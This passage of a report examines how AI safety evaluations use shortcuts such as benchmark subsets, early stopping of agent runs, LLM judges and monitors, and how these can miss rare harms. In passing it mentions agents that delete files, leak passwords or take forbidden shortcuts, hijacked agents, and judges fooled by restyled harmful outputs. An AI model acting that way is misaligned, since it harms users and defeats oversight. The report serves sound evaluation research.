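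A ranking also does not show each model's failure rate. The study does not report how far the estimated rates for held-out models were from the true ones, so its savings of 80% to 99.9% apply only to ranking. Grading replies as just safe or unsafe ignores severity, so a mildly unsuitable reply counts as much as working instructions for a weapon.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates can separate models whose ordinary scores are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look close together, but their log-odds are 3.1 and 6.9, which can be calculated without an item response model. On this 1,000-item benchmark, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one, which is already a clear difference. One unsafe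 response versus three is too little evidence to separate two models, and changing the scale doesn't add any.

Item selection can also hide unusual failures. Before choosing fixed subsets, the researchers discarded items whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less across models. None of their benchmarks had more than 82 models, and if one model out of 82 differs from the rest, the variance is 0.012. The rule therefore removed only items on which all the models got the same result. If every calibration model refused a request and the target model complies, a test on the fixed subset will miss the failure.

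Adaptive selection has much the same weakness, even though it doesn't explicitly remove any items. An item with a 99% chance of a safe response needs about five times the discrimination of an evenly split item to be as informative, so the program will rarely choose it. This is reasonable for ranking similar models, but a safety evaluator may care most about a new model that fails items the others passed.

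Suppose a new model fails on 20 AIR-Bench prompts that every earlier model handled safely. The fixed subset includes none of them. A random sample of six prompts has a 2% chance of including at least one, and a random sample of 38 has about a 12% chance. The evaluator can calculate these chances and raise them by running more prompts.

### When the target model is stronger than the calibration models

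Spagliardi and colleagues drew their held-out models at random from the same pool as the calibration models, so they tested interpolation. A new frontier model is often stronger than every model in the table, so predicting its score requires extrapolation. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested both cases in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 11 methods on 19 capability benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models.

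For interpolation, they calibrated on a random 75% of the models and used the rest as targets. For extrapolation, they calibrated on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. They ran each target model on 50 items, and in further tests on 100 or 200. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Interpolation, 50 items | Interpolation, 200 items | Extrapolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 200 items |
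|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items with a regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with a regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model combined with clustering | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression gives each item in the subset a weight and adds up the weights of the items the model gets right. In interpolation with 50 items, its error across the benchmarks was 2.9 points, 37% lower than that of a plain average over the same number of items. A plain average over 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, so using the table of earlier results reduced the error more here than doubling the sample did. Searching through 10,000 random subsets for the best one reduced the regression's error only to 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning how the subset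 relates to the full score matters more than choosing the items carefully.

In extrapolation, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Running more items hardly helped the regression, because most of its error was systematic. With 200 items, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and the regression by 11.1. Only AIPW, which uses predictions just to adjust the average of a random sample, beat the plain average overall. It had the smaller error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage almost disappeared with 200 items.

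Part of this failure comes from how the regression sets its weights. An item that every calibration model got wrong gets a weight of zero, because the item can't explain any difference between their scores. If a stronger model gets that item right, its predicted score doesn't change. The regression also penalizes large weights, which pulls its predictions towards the calibration models' average score.

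The zero weights also matter for safety tests. If every calibration model refused a dangerous request, that item gets a weight of zero, so the target model could comply with it and still receive the same predicted safety score. This can happen even when the evaluator has run the item and seen the failure, which a plain average would count.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target model was to the calibration models, based on how much more often they were right or wrong on the same items than their overall scores would produce by chance. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for less similar targets. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than a plain average of 100 items, but a higher error for the least similar models.

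### Better selection does not solve the problem

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) improved on both steps. They choose items one at a time, each time adding one whose results are closely related to the full score but overlap little with those of the items already chosen. They predict the score with a regression that also includes pairs of items, since getting two particular items right may mean more than the sum of the two results.

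They tested this method on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 30 calibration models and 10% of the items. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily than the average error does. For the new-family column, they left one model family, such as Qwen or Llama, out of calibration and predicted that family's scores. This column covers six of the seven benchmarks. For the last column, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and predicted the top 30%, as Zhang and colleagues did.

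| Method | Models from the same pool | New model family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items with a pairwise regression | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Item response model combined with clustering | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Average of random items | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The best method predicted almost as well when the target model came from a new family, so a model from an unfamiliar developer does not necessarily require extrapolation. Its predictions and rankings got worse when the target's score lay outside the range of the calibration models. It ordered 92% of pairs correctly when the models came from the same pool as the calibration models, but only 76% when they were stronger than the calibration models. A plain average over randomly chosen questions ordered about 88% correctly in both cases.

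Splitting the models in half is a harsh test, because it leaves a gap between the best calibration model and the weakest target. Bowyer and colleagues also tried an easier version with no gap, drawing the calibration models from the bottom 70%. Their method's error fell to 8.6 points, still more than twice that of the plain average. An evaluator may get a smaller error when predicting a release only slightly stronger than the best model in their table, but neither study tested that case directly.

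The method tends to select items of medium difficulty, which best separate the calibration models. A much stronger model may get all of these items right, and a much weaker one may get them all wrong. In either case, the evaluator can't tell how far the model is outside the range of the calibration models. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for such models. They developed the method mainly for tracking checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) and for comparing settings on non-frontier models.

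### Predicting whole benchmarks

Evaluators can also skip entire benchmarks and predict their scores. This needs only the total scores that developers publish, not results for each item. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 such scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which left 77% of the cells in their table empty.

Their surrogate, BenchPress, first puts percentage scores on a log-odds scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

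overall level + offset for *m* + offset for *b* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The offsets reflect how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark usually are. The two *u* values describe the model's particular strengths, and the two *v* values describe how much the benchmark depends on them. BenchPress fits these numbers to the known scores and converts its predictions back to the original scale. Two pairs predicted hidden scores better than more pairs did. In the completed table, the main pattern was general capability, and the second separated coding and long documents from competition maths and web search.

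When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. This is close to the noise in the data, since changing the software that runs a benchmark can shift a score by more than five points. BenchPress correctly ranked 84% of pairs of models on the same benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

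They also tested how well BenchPress predicts the scores of newer models. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. For example, if a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted.

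The same problem affects the claim that five benchmarks can recover a model's remaining scores to within 3.9 points. That figure also counts measured scores as zero error, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table they used to measure the error. They advise repeating the selection for each new table. A less expensive set of five, covering science, general knowledge, coding and maths, had an error of 4.6 points by the same measure.

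BenchPress uses a second model to estimate how reliable each prediction is, based on how much the results of several prediction methods differ and how much relevant data the table contains. Such an estimate would be useful in any surrogate. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions rated most reliable. Predictions were better when the table included a model whose pattern of scores was very similar to the target's, when more of the target's scores were known, and when the calibration models were more recent.

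A language model can make similar predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned the models' reputations or even memorised their leaderboard scores, neither of which would help with a model released after its training.

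Most of the scores in the table come from maths, coding, agent and knowledge tests, so the results are weak evidence about safety benchmarks. General capability may be a poor guide to whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because developers can train a model to change what it refuses without changing its capability much. With only a predicted total, the evaluator also has no responses to read and can't find out which requests the model mishandled.

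### Choosing between random, fixed and adaptive subsets

A random subset is the best default for a safety evaluation. With 400 random items and a true unsafe rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, no matter how much the target model differs from earlier ones. The evaluator can also apply a regression or AIPW to the same answers later. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a regression on random items did nearly as well as one on the best of 10,000 subsets.

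Before using the regression, the evaluator should check whether the target model falls within the range of the calibration models, starting with its plain average on the random items. If that average is above the best calibration model's score, or close enough that the standard error leaves doubt, the plain average is safer to report. The evaluator should also look for items that the target model failed and nearly all the calibration models passed. Several such items suggest that the target model behaves differently from the earlier models, even if its total score is ordinary.

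Fixed subsets suit repeated tests of similar models, such as checkpoints from one training run. Every model answers the same items, so the evaluator can run the items in one batch and compare the answers directly. The calibration models should cover the whole range of scores that the target models might reach. Bowyer and colleagues ensured this by drawing calibration models from ten score bands of equal width. With only 15 calibration models, their selection method had higher errors than the item response model with clustering. The subset needs replacing as models improve, because items that once separated them become too easy.

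Adaptive testing makes sense when each item is expensive, the budget covers only a few dozen items and the aim is to rank models like those already in the table. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response methods for tests with human graders, but an adaptive test can't choose the next item until the last one is graded, so slow grading delays the whole test. Running items one at a time also loses the energy savings of large batches. If the budget covers several hundred items, the results on AIR-Bench and SafetyBench suggest that choosing items at random will work about as well as adaptive testing, or better.

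An evaluator who uses a fixed or adaptive subset can still guard against unusual failures by also running a random sample of the items the method left out. If the target model fails these items more often than the surrogate predicts, the evaluator should run more of the benchmark before relying on the predicted score.

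## How to replace long agent runs and human graders with predictions

An evaluator who has cut the number of tasks still has to run and grade the rest. Two other surrogates reduce that work. An early outcome predictor estimates from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed, and a judge estimates how a person would grade the output.

### How EarlyEval decides when to stop

Agents often keep working after they have done everything that affects their score. Shi and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. The agent changed one line to fix it at step 23, then kept testing until step 45 without changing the source code again. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same score in about half the steps.

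The program EarlyEval learns from other agents' complete runs on the same benchmark. It cuts each run after every step and pairs each partial run with the final result. About 500 numbers describe each partial run. Some record behaviour, such as how many edits the agent has made, how often it has repeated an action and whether the last test passed. Others summarise the text of the task, the agent's actions and the feedback it received. If the benchmark has a published solution, a third group measures how much the agent's work overlaps with it. The behavioural numbers matter most. Without them, the steps saved on SWE-bench Verified fell from 26% to 16%.

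EarlyEval fits two sets of decision trees to these examples, one to predict success and one to predict failure. It then rescales their outputs on old runs kept out of the training, so that about 95% of the openings with a score of 0.95 should end as predicted. During a new run, it calculates both probabilities after every step, which takes under a millisecond, and stops the agent as soon as

*p*(success) ≥ *s* or *p*(failure) ≥ *f*

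The evaluator sets the thresholds *s* and *f* in advance. When EarlyEval stops a run, the predicted result becomes the score. If neither probability reaches its threshold, the agent runs to the end and gets its real score.

### What early stopping saved

Shi and colleagues simulated the arrival of a new agent (a model together with its scaffold) by leaving out one agent at a time, training on the others and replaying the missing agent's runs. On TerminalBench, which has 89 command-line tasks, they also ran one test that removed every agent with the same model as the missing agent from the training data, and another that removed every agent with the same scaffold. Toolathlon has 108 tasks that require software tools.

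| Benchmark | Agents | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in success rate (points) | Agents with unchanged rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 29% | 1.1 | 81% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 28% | 2.1 | 59% |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 37 | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2.0 | 70% |
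| Toolathlon | 22 | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 29% | 0.9 | 70% |

The rank correlations with the full results were between 0.959 and 0.994. For the TerminalBench and Toolathlon rankings, the researchers used only the failure predictor because the success predictor was unreliable. With a new scaffold on TerminalBench, only 69% of the success predictor's predictions of success were correct.

Input tokens fall by more than steps do because an agent rereads its growing record at every step, so the last steps use the most tokens. If the cost fell by about 30%, as the input tokens did, the $715 pass over SWE-bench Verified would cost about $500. The training runs came from public sources, but an evaluator who had to pay for the other 15 agents' runs would need to test about 50 new agents to break even.

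The average error on SWE-bench Verified is small partly because EarlyEval stopped few runs. It stopped 20.4% of runs as predicted successes, and 6.1% of those predictions were wrong, which added 1.2 points to the estimated success rate. It stopped another 14.4% as predicted failures, and 3.3% of those predictions were wrong, which subtracted 0.5 points. The difference is close to its average overstatement of the agents' scores, which was 0.8 points. Lowering both thresholds to 0.75 would save 63% of the steps but raise the average error to 4.1 points.

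Shi and colleagues chose each threshold using the errors on the same agents that appear in the results, so the errors may be larger for a new agent. They recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development, and full runs for any score a developer publishes.

### Errors on particular agents and tasks

An average error of one point can hide a much larger error for one agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, rebuilt the predictor without the published solutions and tested it on ten models. At a threshold of 0.95, about 95% of its success predictions were right overall, but only 78% of its 235 success predictions for GPT-5 mini were. The 51 false successes would raise that model's estimated success rate on the 500-task benchmark by about ten points if no false failures offset them.

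Weaker agents tended to get more false successes and stronger agents more false failures. Both errors pull scores towards the middle, much as the regressions on benchmark questions did for models outside the calibration range. Cao found no large differences between most pairs of agents, but an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new agent will be an exception. A high threshold doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. A predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) saved 20% of the steps on the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench at a threshold of 0.9, but only 84% of its early predictions were right.

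These predictors may also learn which tasks are hard rather than which runs are failing. Suppose an agent solves one task nine times out of ten and another only once. A predictor that never looks at the runs, and just rates the second task as harder, will rank a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 90% of the time, but it can only guess between two runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate the ability to recognize hard tasks from the ability to recognize failing runs.

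On 67,074 runs by one coding model, EarlyEval ranked such pairs correctly up to 72% of the time before the agent had done anything. When both runs came from the same task, it was right 45% to 52% of the time during the first five steps, which is about chance, and its accuracy stayed below 58% even at the end. The researchers' own predictors also did worse on stronger agents. Across 17 models, these predictors ranked same-task pairs correctly 83% of the time for the weakest model and less than half the time for the two strongest.

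A predictor that mainly recognises hard tasks may be enough to estimate an average score. It is less helpful for finding out whether a change has improved an agent, which is the use Shi and colleagues have in mind. If the new version can solve some tasks that earlier agents failed, the predictor may stop those runs and record them as failures.

### Why a clean opening does not clear a run

Many safety tests count a run as unsafe if the agent does one harmful thing at any point. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses this rule and counts only actions the agent carried out, not those it only proposed or that the software blocked. Under such a rule, the evaluator can stop a run at the first confirmed violation, because later steps can't change the verdict. Until then, the run can't be judged safe, because a violation may come at the next step.

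Predicting whether an agent will succeed doesn't help evaluators find harmful behavior. An agent can fix a bug correctly and then delete someone's files while tidying up, or fail at its task and leak a password along the way. In the file path example, the evaluator would never see what the agent did in steps 24 to 45.

If each harmful run contained one harmful action and these actions were spread evenly over all steps, cutting 26% of the steps would hide 26% of the harmful actions. A true rate of 4% would then appear as about 3%. More would be hidden if agents tend to do irreversible things, such as sending or publishing their work, near the end of a run. The same is true if agents that get stuck are more inclined to try forbidden shortcuts, because the failure predictor stops those runs. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping 14.4% of runs saved 15.4% of all steps, so the stopped runs must have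 been longer than average.

An evaluator could train a predictor of harm instead, but training one takes many examples of harmful runs, and there are few examples of rare harms. Until someone has tested such a predictor, it is safer to stop runs early only when measuring success rates, and to let agents finish safety tasks unless they have already broken a rule.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

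One way to build a judge is to train a language model on examples that people have graded. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used two judges of this kind. The first, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, learned from 2,640 responses to unsafe requests, which people had marked as fulfilling or refusing the request. The second, Meta's Llama Guard 3, learned to recognise harmful content from a standard list of hazards. The two judges gave different results for how further training had affected a model's safety. This is unsurprising, because a response can engage with a dangerous request without containing anything harmful.

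The other way is to give a general-purpose model written instructions. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), GPT-4o received the user's request, the safety rules for the task and the full record of the agent's run. It returned a verdict, the step at which the agent broke a rule and an explanation. For 50 other tasks, the harm was clicking on a pop-up window, so code could check the position of the click instead.

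To find out how good a judge is, an evaluator compares its verdicts with people's. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 3.5, with these results on 855 responses:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 79 | 4 |
| Person: safe | 35 | 737 |

The judge agreed with the person in 816 cases, or 95%. It flagged 79 of the 83 unsafe responses (95% sensitivity) and passed 737 of the 772 safe ones (95% specificity). But only 79 of its 114 flags were correct, and it put the unsafe rate at 13.3%, compared with the person's 9.7%.

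Agreement on its own can be misleading when most responses are safe. A judge that called all 855 responses safe would agree with the person 90% of the time and miss every unsafe one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave the same number of "unsafe" verdicts at random. Here it is 79.5%, so *κ* is (0.954 − 0.795)/(1 − 0.795), or 0.78.

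Correcting for chance agreement can turn a high agreement rate into a low score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompted judges on the same responses in six languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 99% of the time but scored only 0.09 on a measure similar to kappa, because it had given nearly every response the same verdict. The judges were generally more reliable on violence and other obvious harms.

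Some judges produce a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which a response counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more unsafe responses but produces more false alarms. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) chose its threshold by comparing the judge's decisions with the majority votes of three people on 225 responses. If people review everything the judge flags, false alarms only take up their time, so a low threshold makes sense. In the table above, they would read 114 responses instead of 855, but would miss the four unsafe responses that the judge did not flag.

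### How style and the kind of model change the errors

A judge's error rates hold only for outputs like those it was tested on. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three styles. People who graded the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original verdicts. The table shows the share of harmful responses that four judges missed.

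| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one counts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. But the HarmBench judge missed 18 of the stories and only six of the originals. A model that often answers in stories would look safer under this judge than one that gives the same harmful content plainly.

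All four judges date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Larger models seem to miss fewer failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges of different sizes gave a mild or passing grade to a conversation that GPT-5 had rated a severe failure. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so 44% of the time, while judges with 35 and 122 billion did so about 10% of the time. When GPT-5 rated the conversations again, it did so 4% of the time. Because GPT-5 supplied the reference ratings, these rates exclude any failures it missed itself.

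*DailySafe* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a current judge model, agreed with a manual check on 269 of 300 safety verdicts (89.7%). Without a breakdown of the 31 disagreements, the rate at which it missed harm could be anywhere from zero to quite high.

Changing the system under test can also change a judge's errors. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge graded agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. It missed almost no unsafe behavior in either case, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% without memory to 17% with it. Memory raised the unsafe rate from 10% to 21% in the human grader's labels and from 13% to 34% in the judge's, so the judge made the effect of memory look almost twice as large.

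*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. These figures understate judges' usual accuracy because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, since they tended to make the same mistakes. Both this study and *Know Thy Judge* found that judges can be much less accurate when someone deliberately tries to get harmful outputs past a model or its judge.

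### Ambiguous verdicts and unstable rankings

Some outputs are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe, and how an evaluator scores them can change which model ranks higher. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, collected 715,312 judge-scored evaluations of 26 small models (124 million to 4 billion parameters). Each response scored 0 if harmful, 1 if safe and 0.5 if ambiguous. The models often produced irrelevant or garbled text, much of which was rated ambiguous. On HarmBench, 92% of one small DeepSeek model's responses were rated ambiguous.

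Two of the models show how this affects a ranking. On AIR-Bench, 7% of the responses from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, were harmful, 69% ambiguous and 24% safe. For the much more capable Llama 3.2 1B, the shares were 42%, 8% and 50%. The table gives the average scores calculated from these shares under four ways of treating the ambiguous responses.

| Ambiguous responses count as | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
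|---|---|---|
| Half safe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Safe | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Left out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Llama is safer under one rule and GPT-2 is safer under the other three, even though all four rules are applied to the same outputs. GPT-2 probably has a low rate of harm because it can't carry out the requests. Making it more capable without changing anything else might well make it more dangerous.

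Incoherent output can also make a model look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions, and it then answered many safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe.

Shaik and colleagues also compared two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 6,400 HarmBench responses from 16 models. The judges agreed on 75% of the responses and gave opposite verdicts on only 4%. But GPT-4o labeled 432 responses harmful and Llama labeled 997, so switching from GPT-4o to Llama more than doubled the measured rate of harm, from 6.8% to 15.6%. Changing how ambiguous responses were treated moved a model an average of 7.4 places in the ranking with GPT-4o as judge and 4.5 with Llama. On SimpleSafetyTests, which uses short, simple prompts, the average was about one place.

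The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. About 77% of its evaluations come from one benchmark, SALAD-Bench, whose judge gives only a probability of harm, so the researchers created the ambiguous group themselves by choosing two thresholds for each model. Ambiguous verdicts were much less common for models with 7 billion parameters or more, so the problem matters most for small or damaged models. Evaluators can guard against it without extra work by publishing the harmful, ambiguous and safe shares separately.

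### The developers' case for judges

A judge can grade 715,312 responses, which nobody could pay experts to do, and it applies the same written rules to each one. People also disagree about hard cases. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on 80% of 160 agent runs, and the judge, GPT-5.4, matched individual people 78% of the time. On a sample of 80, the judges in *Chain of Risk* (2026) agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Agreement can be very high when the rules are clear. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 97% of 216 agent runs, and the judge matched them on 96% of the runs where they agreed.

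These are good reasons to use a judge for work that people could not do at all, but they don't show that its mistakes are harmless. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the two human graders agreed with each other on 128 runs, and the judge's verdict differed from theirs on 19 of those. Disagreement between people explains little in such cases. People's individual mistakes also partly cancel out when several of them grade the same response, whereas a judge that misses harm in stories will keep missing it in the same way, and its consistency makes the error harder to notice.

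Agreement figures also depend on how researchers calculate them. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports 97% agreement between people and its judge on the risk of agents' actions, but it counts neighbouring scores on a four-point scale as agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between people on helpfulness rises from 50% to 68%. An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no safety verdict should check the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold they plan to use. This check requires human grades, which limits how much human work a judge can save.

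### When one prediction feeds another

An evaluator may use several surrogates in one test, for example by stopping an agent's run early and giving the shortened record to a judge. Suppose that people would find 100 harmful runs among 1,000 complete ones, and that early stopping hides the harmful action in 20 of them. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% then flags 76 of the 80 harmful actions it can see. The sensitivity of the whole procedure is the product of the two steps:

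0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

The judge also flags about 46 of the other 920 runs, so the evaluator reports 122 unsafe runs, or 12.2%. That is close to the true 10%, even though the judge caught only 76 of the 100 harmful actions and more than a third of its flags are false alarms. The judge may do worse in practice, because records that break off mid-task are another change in the kind of text it has to grade.

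Errors also add up when an evaluator trains one surrogate on another's verdicts. If a predictor matches a judge 95% of the time and the judge matches people 90% of the time, the predictor matches people between 85% and 95% of the time. It reaches 95% only if it corrects a mistake every time it disagrees with the judge. If the two kinds of error are independent, the figure is 86%. A developer who reports only the 95% has shown how often the predictor matches the judge, but not how often it matches people.

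Some of the shortened benchmarks in the previous section have this problem. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their item parameters for four safety benchmarks to grades from language-model judges, so their method predicts how those judges would rank a new model. If the judges miss a kind of harm, the calibration data won't reflect it, and running more items won't reveal it.

Testing each surrogate separately does not show how they behave together. To check the whole procedure more reliably, evaluators can pick some tasks at random, let the agent finish them, have people grade the complete runs, and compare those grades with the procedure's results. The sample should include runs that the predictor would have stopped and outputs that the judge passed, because harm can go unseen in both.

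## How to test a surrogate on rare failures

Testing a surrogate on a random sample of complete runs shows how well it handles ordinary cases, but the sample may contain no rare failures. To find out whether the surrogate recognises rare failures, an evaluator has to test it on examples of them and use measures that don't hide those results in an overall average.

### A million outputs with 100 failures

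Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a surrogate grades them all with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| | Surrogate: harmful | Surrogate: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Truly safe | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The surrogate labels 99.9% of the outputs correctly, but an evaluator who called every output safe would be correct on 99.99%. Counting the surrogate's flags gives 1,080 failures instead of 100, so the estimated failure rate is about eleven times the true rate.

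The false alarms are fairly easy to remove, because running the full evaluation on the 1,080 flagged outputs takes about a thousandth as much work as running it on all one million. The 20 missed failures are much harder to find, because they make up about one in 50,000 of the outputs the surrogate passed.

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on the base rate, which is how common failures are:

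precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In this example, the surrogate's precision is 7%. Its precision would be 89% if 1% of the outputs were harmful, and 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs. Many benchmarks contain far more failures than ordinary use does, so their precision figures are too optimistic.

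A detector of hijacked AI agents can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random run without an attack, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector. If attackers hijacked 2% of runs, that detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If they hijacked 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Several of the detectors also flagged harmless runs more often when those runs were hard to tell from attacks, so specificity (the share of harmless runs a detector doesn't flag) depends on which harmless runs the evaluator includes.

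According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were false. The same monitors would produce a higher share of false alarms wherever unsafe runs are rarer than in that study's data.

An evaluator can correct for the base rate by recalculating precision at a realistic one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before they happen, does this with a rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that misses exactly 25% can meet this standard with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%. If failures occurred once in 10,000 outputs, the limit would be about 0.003%.

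### A tiny error on the wrong side of the threshold

Many surrogates predict a score, and the evaluator counts every score beyond some threshold as a failure. Li and Xiu (2010) proved in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* that such a surrogate can predict scores almost perfectly and still get the failure rate completely wrong.

In their simplest example, a system fails when its score is below zero. The true score is exactly zero for every input, so the system never fails. Suppose the surrogate predicts −0.001 every time. Its error is only 0.001, but its estimated failure rate is 100%. Making the error a thousand times smaller doesn't help, because −0.000001 is still below zero.

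When failures are rare, a surrogate can miss all of them and still have a very low average error. Suppose the full evaluation scores harm from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.9 as a failure. Out of a million outputs, 100 score 0.91 and the rest score 0.1. A surrogate predicts 0.89 for the 100 failures and is exactly right about everything else. Its average error is only 0.000002, but it finds none of the failures because all its predictions fall below 0.9.

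### Running the full evaluation near the threshold

Li and Xiu suggest predicting every input's score with the surrogate, then running the full evaluation wherever the prediction is within a chosen margin, *γ*, of the threshold. The full evaluation's result replaces the prediction for those inputs. In the invented example, a margin of 0.05 sends all 100 harmful outputs to the full evaluation, and the estimated failure rate becomes exactly right.

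They also prove how wide the margin has to be. If *E* is the surrogate's root-mean-square error over all inputs and *ε* is the largest acceptable error in the failure rate, it is enough that

*γ* > *E*/√*ε*

Outside the margin, the surrogate gives a wrong verdict only if its error is larger than *γ*, and a small *E* limits how often that happens. In the example, *E* is 0.0002, and the formula gives a margin of about 0.063 for an estimate within 1 in 100,000 of the true rate. A less accurate surrogate also works, but it requires a wider margin and more full evaluations.

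Evaluators rarely know *E*, so Li and Xiu also give a version that needs no margin. It sorts the inputs by how close the surrogate's predictions are to the threshold, runs the full model on the closest 100 and corrects the estimate. It repeats this with the next 100 until a batch leaves the estimate unchanged.

They tried this on a simple equation for exponential decay with a random rate, in which about 0.35% of a million inputs were failures. The surrogates were polynomials, which fitted the equation better at higher degrees. The table compares each result with the result of running the full model on all million inputs.

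| Degree of polynomial | Full runs before stopping | Error in failure rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 28,700 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |
| 15 | 200 | 0 |

The best surrogates needed 200 or 300 full runs to give the same answer as a million. But with the degree-5 polynomial, the method stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of about 70% of the failure rate. The estimate can look settled when a batch of runs doesn't change it, even if the surrogate still makes wrong predictions further from the threshold.

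### Confident errors far from the threshold

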